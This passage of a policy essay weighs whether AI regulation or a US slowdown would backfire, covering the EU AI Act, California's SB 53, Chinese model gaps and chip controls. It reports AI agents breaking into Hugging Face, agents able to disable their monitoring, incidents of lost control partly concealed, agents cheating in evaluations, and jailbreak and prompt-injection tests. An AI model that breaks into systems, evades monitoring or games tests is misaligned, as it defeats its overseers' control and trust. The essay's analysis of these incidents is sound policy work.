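So far, Meta's refusal seems to have led to little more than extra paperwork. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, says that more than thirty providers received them, and that the copyright questions went especially to those that had skipped voluntary talks or not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not announced any fines.

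Although OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, the AI Office questioned them too, about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It had decided that the information they had volunteered was insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026)). One reason is that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before the model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models. If the exemption applies, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments largely outside the Act.

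### Delayed products and postponed rules

People in the EU have often had to wait for AI products. Google released its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about four months after the United States and Britain, because it first had to satisfy the Irish privacy regulator. Apple held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, and called the regulators unpredictable.

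All these disputes began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and most concerned privacy or competition law. They show that companies will withhold a product when they dislike a rule, and that European customers get products late as a result. They are not evidence that development moves to less careful developers, since Google and Apple had already built their products for other markets and released them in Europe after a few months.

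Companies and governments have had more success weakening the rules. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

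Industry had lobbied for a delay, but governments were not ready either. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission about their national contact points, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The postponement partly supports the futility claim, since a legislature can pass a strict law and then back down before it takes effect. But the amendment kept the duties for general-purpose models, and their enforcement began on schedule, six days after the amendment came into force. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

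American states face pressure from companies and from the federal government, which has opposed state rules for frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Several states have still settled on much the same approach, perhaps because published safety frameworks require so little of companies.

### Developers below the threshold

Even if no developers leave, a law can still help the wrong ones by covering some and missing others. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly for this reason, and DeepSeek soon provided an example. Training a model takes roughly six operations for each parameter it uses per token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company published in December 2024, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A month later,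 DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's best public one.

European law has a partial remedy because the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk. California's law has another gap. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* shows that an early draft of SB 53 had a compute threshold but no dollar threshold. The final law excuses developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, however much they have raised from investors. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling anything.

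Such a company is not wholly exempt, because every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report for its models, whatever its revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But a company that never releases a model may have little to report. There is also no evidence that small developers are generally less careful than large ones.

Open-weight models are harder to cover at any threshold. SB 1047's shutdown duty would have applied only to models under a company's direct control (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). The Commission can order a provider to withdraw an open-weight model from the European market, but people who have already downloaded it will keep it. If an open-weight model is a close substitute for closed ones, a law that binds only the developers of closed models removes less danger than it appears to,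 as with the Fable 5 ban.

### What the EU's privacy law did to competition

Legislators set thresholds partly to protect small companies from the cost of compliance. If a law required every developer to spend €5 million on legal work and testing, a start-up with €20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue. A law without an exemption may therefore drive out small competitors and strengthen the largest companies.

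Economists have studied this effect since the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites, which rely on outside companies for services such as advertising and counting visitors. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to drop small suppliers and keep large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook.

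This is probably the best evidence that a law can reward the wrong companies. Few firms had done more than Facebook to provoke demands for privacy rules, and its parent company was later fined €1.2 billion under the GDPR. However, the changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, lasting only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

Rebecca Janßen and three colleagues found larger effects in a study of 4.1 million smartphone apps available in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led to the removal of about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused personal data, in which case the law was working as intended, but others were surely harmless products whose makers could not afford a lawyer.

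Frontier AI differs because a company that can afford to train such a model has already raised hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost of writing a safety framework is unlikely to decide whether it survives. The cost could matter more to smaller companies that adapt existing models. If compliance costs do remove some developers, having fewer of them raises the risk in some race models and lowers it in others. It matters more for safety whether the companies that survive are less careful than those that leave, and the GDPR studies can't show that for AI.

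### The risks of admitting a problem

Rules that depend on disclosure also give critics more to use against a company that looks hard for dangers. The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the special safeguards that its own framework required at that level.

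OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous. The state has not announced a penalty.

If OpenAI had given the model a lower rating, or had promised less in its framework, the Midas Project would have had no case. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague plan carries less legal risk than a precise one.

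California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack raises the same difficulty. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 under its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its discovery that agents inside the company could disable their monitoring. OpenAI complained that the state had singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

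But the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators the details. OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company could conclude from the complaint that it should publish less, or that hiding incidents gets developers sued.

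The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, the two defendants would pay $400,000 in total for 80 incidents, which would hardly influence a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations in other ways, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, so the final cost could be far higher.

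Legislators could make honesty less of a disadvantage by requiring every developer to run the same tests, so that none could avoid bad results by not looking for them. They could also let companies report some problems in confidence. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the EU AI Act requires developers to make certain disclosures directly to regulators, while California requires them to disclose publicly. SB 53 lets California verify some of what companies claim, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

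### Making rivals pay for safety too

A law can also help careful developers by making their rivals pay for precautions the careful developers already take. Suppose one company spends $300 million a year on safety and its rival spends $50 million. If a law requires at least $200 million, the careful company pays nothing extra, and its cost disadvantage shrinks from $250 million to $100 million. The rival also becomes safer, so the law does the opposite of what the backfire claim predicts.

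Senator Scott Wiener's office made this case for SB 53, saying the bill would turn the voluntary commitments of companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta into law and "establish a level playing field". Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The endorsement is unsurprising, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and so gave up little by supporting the bill.

xAI offers some evidence that the mechanism works. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. The EU's duties began on 2 August, shortly after xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the code, and later that month the company published a report on Grok 4. The criticism alone might have been enough to produce it. But the law at least asked the same of xAI as of its critics, which no voluntary promise by Anthropic could have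 done.

The benefit is small as long as the law requires only disclosure. SB 53 makes a careless developer describe its precautions, but doesn't make it spend the $200 million in the example. SB 1047 would have come closer to requiring that spending, because its audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases would have cost careless developers more than careful ones. It would also have given developers a stronger reason to leave California, if leaving would have exempted them.

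California may soon consider rules that limit development itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes several AI bills that legislators introduced on 7 December 2026. SB 27 would cap the share of compute that a company may use for AI research, require minimum spending on safety, and make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. It could also let the state limit how fast capabilities advance. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. Mowshowitz supports SB 27, but says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. The calm response to SB 53 is little guide to what would happen if SB 27 passed, because companies would gain far more by leaving to avoid a cap on their research than to avoid publishing a framework.

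## What a US slowdown would do to Chinese developers

Most people who say that slowing AI would backfire argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would overtake them and be less careful. Whether this is true depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are, what precautions they take, and how fast they could advance without American models to learn from.

### How far behind Chinese models are

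Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. Since 2023, the highest-scoring model has always been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. CAISI used a method borrowed from school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty based on which tasks each model solved. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

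The difference comes largely from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test | Could developers see the questions? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school contest mathematics | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Fixing reported faults in software | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 44% |

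A developer can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to. The mathematics test is also too easy to measure the difference between the two models, because scores are capped at 100%. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times DeepSeek's.

Percentage gaps between US and Chinese models are hard to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. A gap of 3% could mean that Chinese models have nearly caught up, or that both countries' models answer nearly all the test questions correctly.

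Most other measurements from 2026 put the gap at four to eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu's June model about as capable as one OpenAI released six months earlier, and only four months behind on hacking. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish. But by late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning of a lag of up to nine months.

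Most of these comparisons cover only models that anyone can use. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April. In CAISI's tests, the model scored 57% on a benchmark that measures the ability to exploit software flaws, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know less about them.

### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

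Chinese developers publish less about safety. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The paper also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

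Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did somewhat better. CAISI found that, even with a public jailbreak, it refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious. In tests, no publicly known attack took control of it through instructions planted in emails or documents. But GLM-5.2 never refused to build a working exploit when the request gave no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Zhipu had published no results of its own on safeguards.

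These sources have obvious interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises, and CAISI belongs to an agency whose work includes advancing American leadership in AI. A Just Security summary of five CAISI reports called Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", and its author wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". The test results could still be right, and anyone can check many of them because the models are open-weight.

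A more serious problem is that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu may use on its commercial service, but tested the American models with their public filters switched on. This is a fair test of the danger from an open-weight model, since anyone can run one unfiltered, but a less fair test of how carefully Zhipu trained GLM-5.2.

Refusing bad requests also has little to do with keeping control of a system that pursues its own goals. The worst loss-of-control incident made public so far happened at OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That may be because American companies disclose more and run more capable agents, but the incident makes it hard to assume that an American lead is safe.

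The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba from China, and xAI and Meta from the United States, all received a D or D−. The institute gives credit for publishing policies and sharing information, which Chinese companies do less, partly because their government already regulates them. Even so, the ratings suggest that the danger from a Chinese company taking the lead depends heavily on which American company it overtakes, and that the danger would stay about the same if Zhipu overtook Meta.

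China regulates the launch of public chatbots more strictly than America does. Since August 2023, a company launching a chatbot for the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Under the accompanying technical standard, companies were supposed to test their models on a bank of forbidden questions and make them refuse at least 95%. But the standard is mostly about political content, discrimination and privacy, and the rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. In September 2025 Chinese authorities published a framework that covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

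Chinese developers' habit of publishing model weights is a more definite reason for concern. The habit may be changing, since Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private. The laboratories could then monitor misuse as American companies do, although the models would be harder for outsiders to inspect.

A follower may also be careless because it is desperate to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public statements that China is racing, and they note that much of the talk of a race has come from American companies with something to gain. They add that China might start racing if it came to believe there was a race. Their evidence about China's intentions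 is mostly public, and a government could keep a programme secret. But if they are right, an American slowdown might make China less hurried.

### How followers catch up

Some of the ways Chinese companies catch up would stop working if American companies stood still. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in Chinese research. They argue that today's gap matters less than the gap there would be if American companies slowed down.

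In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with a tenth of the compute can keep up only if it uses that compute far more efficiently, whether by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, or learning from their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tried to work out how much each of these contributes.

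Chinese researchers have invented important methods, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. Epoch AI doubts that they can consistently out-invent richer rivals, because testing ideas takes compute too. Copying is quicker than inventing. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, had imitators within months, some of them trained with several times less compute. But a copier still has to train a new model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. They read Chinese papers, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

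Distillation favours followers most clearly, because it lets them skip much of the expensive trial and error. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones using about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

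Smaller distilled copies lose more of the original's ability. R1 scored about 72% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. A copy also lacks whatever the original refuses to reveal, which may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly in tests of how well models exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code. K3 managed a full takeover in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. The testers had switched off such filters on the American models. Claude's filters could explain the gap, but Moonshot may simply not have trained K3 much on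 hacking, and CAISI described its results as preliminary.

Other specialists think people exaggerate the importance of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says it gives Chinese laboratories a useful head start but is far from the main source of their progress, and that cutting off access would not slow that progress much. Nathan Lambert, who studies open-weight models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Chinese laboratories are not using the strongest American models as teachers in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. He thinks doing so would cost too much and help too little. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* adds that Americans have accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation, not the whole industry.

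Theft would be faster than any of these. Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, including abilities that its filters hide, and needs only enough chips to run it.

All these routes except a company's own research depend on someone else going first, so they can help a follower get close to the leader but not pass one that has stopped. An American slowdown could therefore produce negative leakage, as Germany's solar subsidies did.

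### How much time a US halt might buy

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used in race models, published *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that to catch up if the United States halted, about a year, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods.

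Those two figures imply how much the group thinks China's progress depends on the United States. If China is six months behind and would need 12 months to reach a frontier that had stopped advancing, it would be moving at half its present speed. For the full range of lags, four to eight months, it would be moving at between a third and two-thirds of its present speed. If distillation hardly matters, China would keep most of its speed and catch up in little more than four to eight months.

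The one-year estimate is a judgement, and it depends on what the United States halts. One of the group's proposals would stop companies from improving their models but let them keep serving customers. Chinese developers could then keep distilling the best existing American models, and might catch up in less than a year. Pulling ahead would be slower, because they would have no stronger model to copy. For someone worried about losing the lead, the time China needs to overtake matters more than the time it needs to catch up, and nobody has estimated that separately.

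The AI Futures Project wants American companies to speed up again before the full year is over if China is about to take the lead. Officials would have to know the size of the gap at the time, but the estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from two to eight months. The officials might end the slowdown too late, or end it early out of fear and lose much of the time they had gained.

The group thinks the time would be worth having. As an illustration, it takes the same 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed that Gan borrowed, and supposes that good regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. Because a 40% chance is still appalling, the group prefers an international agreement, which it thinks could gain years or even decades. It also hopes that China might follow an American example without an agreement.

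Its most surprising argument is that a slowdown could lengthen the usable lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. In a made-up example, a company is eight months ahead, but spies steal each new model a month after it is finished, so its usable lead is one month. If the company stops for three months and improves its security enough to prevent the theft, it keeps a five-month lead. Racing can therefore be a poor way to stay ahead when rivals can steal the result.

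That argument works only if companies improve their security during the pause. RAND considers full protection against the most capable states impossible for now, so three months would surely not be enough to achieve it. But even partial improvements could delay a theft.

### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic starts from many of the same facts but recommends something different. *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling and distillation, and in 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then spreads cheap AI through its own economy faster than America does, sells it to poorer countries, and uses it for hacking and repression.

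Anthropic argues that companies in a close race will skip safety tests and that governments will hesitate to regulate them. This matches the race models in which a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing it. Anthropic also thinks China would be more willing to discuss safety if it were far behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that a healthy lead gives a country time it can "cash in" for safety work. Rendall and colleagues answer that the country would have to want to use the time that way. They say that the Trump administration has announced its aim of global dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. China might also attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

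Neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes an American slowdown, so the paper cannot show that a slowdown would backfire, and one of its claims suggests otherwise. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through their talent, evasion of chip controls and large-scale distillation. If that is true, they depend heavily on American progress and would slow down if it stopped. Closing the loopholes would also make a pause safer, because a rival 12 to 24 months behind needs at least a year to catch up even at its present speed. The policies Anthropic recommends are compatible with a slowdown, although the company sells AI in competition with China and so has commercial reasons to prefer going faster.

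### Chip controls as restraint on a rival

The United States has already tried to restrain Chinese developers directly. In October 2022 it banned selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. It has since loosened some of the rules, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chip into China under certain conditions.

Chinese executives say the controls hurt. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who said American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said the gap with the United States may be widening, according to Epoch AI. Domestic chips have not made up the shortfall. Huawei is expected to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic.

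Critics say the controls pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient and to build their own chips. Chinese companies are indeed efficient. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's comparable model, though its figure for OpenAI's model is a guess. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. But companies with less money would have economised anyway, and American developers can adopt the methods Chinese companies publish and run them on far more chips.

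The effect on China's chip industry is harder to judge. Beijing was spending heavily on it years before 2022, so the controls did not start that effort. They probably helped Chinese chipmakers find customers, and in 2025 Beijing discouraged companies from buying some chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. Epoch AI doubts that the gap between US and Chinese AI will narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less certain about the longer term.

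Chinese developers have gained access to restricted chips despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the law covers selling chips but not renting them remotely. According to The Decoder, the White House official Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot also had access to restricted Nvidia chips.

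The evidence is too weak to support Anthropic's description of the controls as "incredibly successful". Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind the best American ones, and have usually been much closer. This could mean that the controls stopped China from catching up or that they made little difference, because nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done with all the chips they wanted. No Chinese model has taken the lead on Epoch AI's index, which so far counts against the claim that the controls backfired.

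Chip supply would matter even more during an American pause. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in well under half the usual time. A government that paused its own industry while selling chips to its rival would lose much of the time it had gained. It would also have to address the renting of data centres abroad, which the present rules allow. But tighter controls may also convince Beijing that it is in a race and make it less willing to accept a joint limit.

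## Building at the frontier for the sake of safety

Anthropic's case for a long American lead resembles the reasoning behind the founding of OpenAI and then Anthropic, which was that if someone is going to build powerful AI anyway, careful people should get there first. Other sceptics of restraint would rather stay out of the race and speed up technologies that protect people from AI and other dangers. Both approaches are forms of safety-focused acceleration, but only the first depends on the good intentions of whoever leads.

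### Why a careful company might join the race

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the fuller text, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

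Altman started from the claim that slowing AI is futile and concluded that he should help build it. A careful company that leads can decide what precautions the most capable system gets. Its researchers can study the best models, and rivals may copy its methods. But the conclusion holds only if the new company is more careful than the companies it overtakes, stays that way, and does not speed up the race too much.

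The invented risks used earlier, 5% if a careful developer leads and 20% if a careless one does, show how these conditions interact. Suppose the careless developer is certain to lead unless a careful one enters, and entering gives the careful one a 70% chance of leading. Entry then reduces total risk from 20% to 9.5%, so it is worthwhile unless the extra competition more than doubles the risk from both developers. If the careless developer's risk is only 8%, entry reduces the total to 5.9%, and the benefit disappears if competition raises both developers' risks by about 36%.

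The value of studying the best AI models depends on what other ways people have to learn about the dangers. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology's dangers both by building more of it and by waiting. Building is risky because it can't be undone, but people are impatient, so waiting has a downside too. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. A company at the frontier learns things that others can't, but this alone doesn't justify how fast it builds.

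### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI 2015). Its founders said they wanted a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests when human-level AI came within reach. They encouraged researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents. In an email that OpenAI later released, Altman said he planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

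As a non-profit, OpenAI could not raise enough money for the computing power it wanted, so it created a commercial arm in 2019. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and said it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a board member, later said the board learned of the launch from Twitter.

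In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The dispute was at most partly about safety, but it showed how little power the board had once employees and investors had so much to lose. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in 2025, although the non-profit still formally controls the company.

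OpenAI almost certainly sped up the race to sell chatbots. Google, the company that OpenAI's founders hoped to beat, had been more cautious than OpenAI about releasing this technology. It had built a comparable system, LaMDA, but held it back from general release, partly because it worried about false or offensive answers. After ChatGPT's success, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company announced its Bard chatbot within about ten weeks.

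The effect on the underlying research is harder to estimate. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017 and were training very large models before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI probably sped up products and investment more than scientific discoveries. But investment pays for larger models, so the effects on investment and research are hard to separate for long.

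### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. He wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. Personal quarrels played a part too. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* describes a long struggle between Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman over control of the language-model projects.

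Anthropic at first tried not to speed up the AI race. It trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and withheld it from the public for about a year. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front, to keep its safety research relevant, but not at the front. The commenter doubted that the company had acted this way, because Claude seemed better than anything else available to the public when it was released.

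In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. Anthropic also told them that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the tests for which it published results. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the company, five years after its founding, as one of the most aggressive at building larger models.

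In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's stated reasons for existing, Matuschak complained that Anthropic never discussed the enormous incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would face, or explained why they would resist. Anthropic did resist some of these incentives, as its dispute with the Pentagon shows, but it gave up the idea of staying behind the leading developer.

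In return, rivals adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, although Dubach points out that shared pressure from regulators could also explain this.

xAI is a less flattering test. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and launched xAI in July 2023, less than four months after signing the letter that asked for a pause. Hagy (2023) reported that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and were racing each other to build a version that wouldn't. Three years later, a panel of experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Being afraid of AI evidently doesn't make a founder careful, so supporters of this strategy need evidence of a company's conduct.

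### How the developers compare

The panel's finding about xAI comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. They averaged the letter grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores and points out that they cover technical work, governance and transparency, and don't certify how safely a particular model behaves.

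The security company Gray Swan tests behaviour directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) records how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Developer | Safety Index grade, July 2026 | Model tested by Gray Swan | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
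| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Anthropic has the best reputation and the best grade, but its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. OpenAI's model had the lowest rate, less than five months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. One Google model cheated nearly eight times as often as the other, so a customer's choice of model can matter more than the company that made it.

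Both measures have gaps. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack, and the institute that publishes it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Gray Swan's scenarios may not predict what agents do over weeks of real work. Cheating is also a general problem. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

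A company's ranking can also change quickly. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasised the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. In the previous edition, every company received a D or an F for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, according to Fortune (2025). The best grade in July was a C−.

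Nobody knows how such grades translate into a probability of disaster. xAI did much worse than Anthropic and OpenAI on both measures, which gives some support to the view that it matters who leads. Its comparison with Google DeepMind is less clear, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more often than xAI's model. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is small, and which of them does better depends on the measure, so they have equally weak safety cases for racing each other.

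### Speeding up protection

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop in a world of many independent powers. He thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before new weapons.

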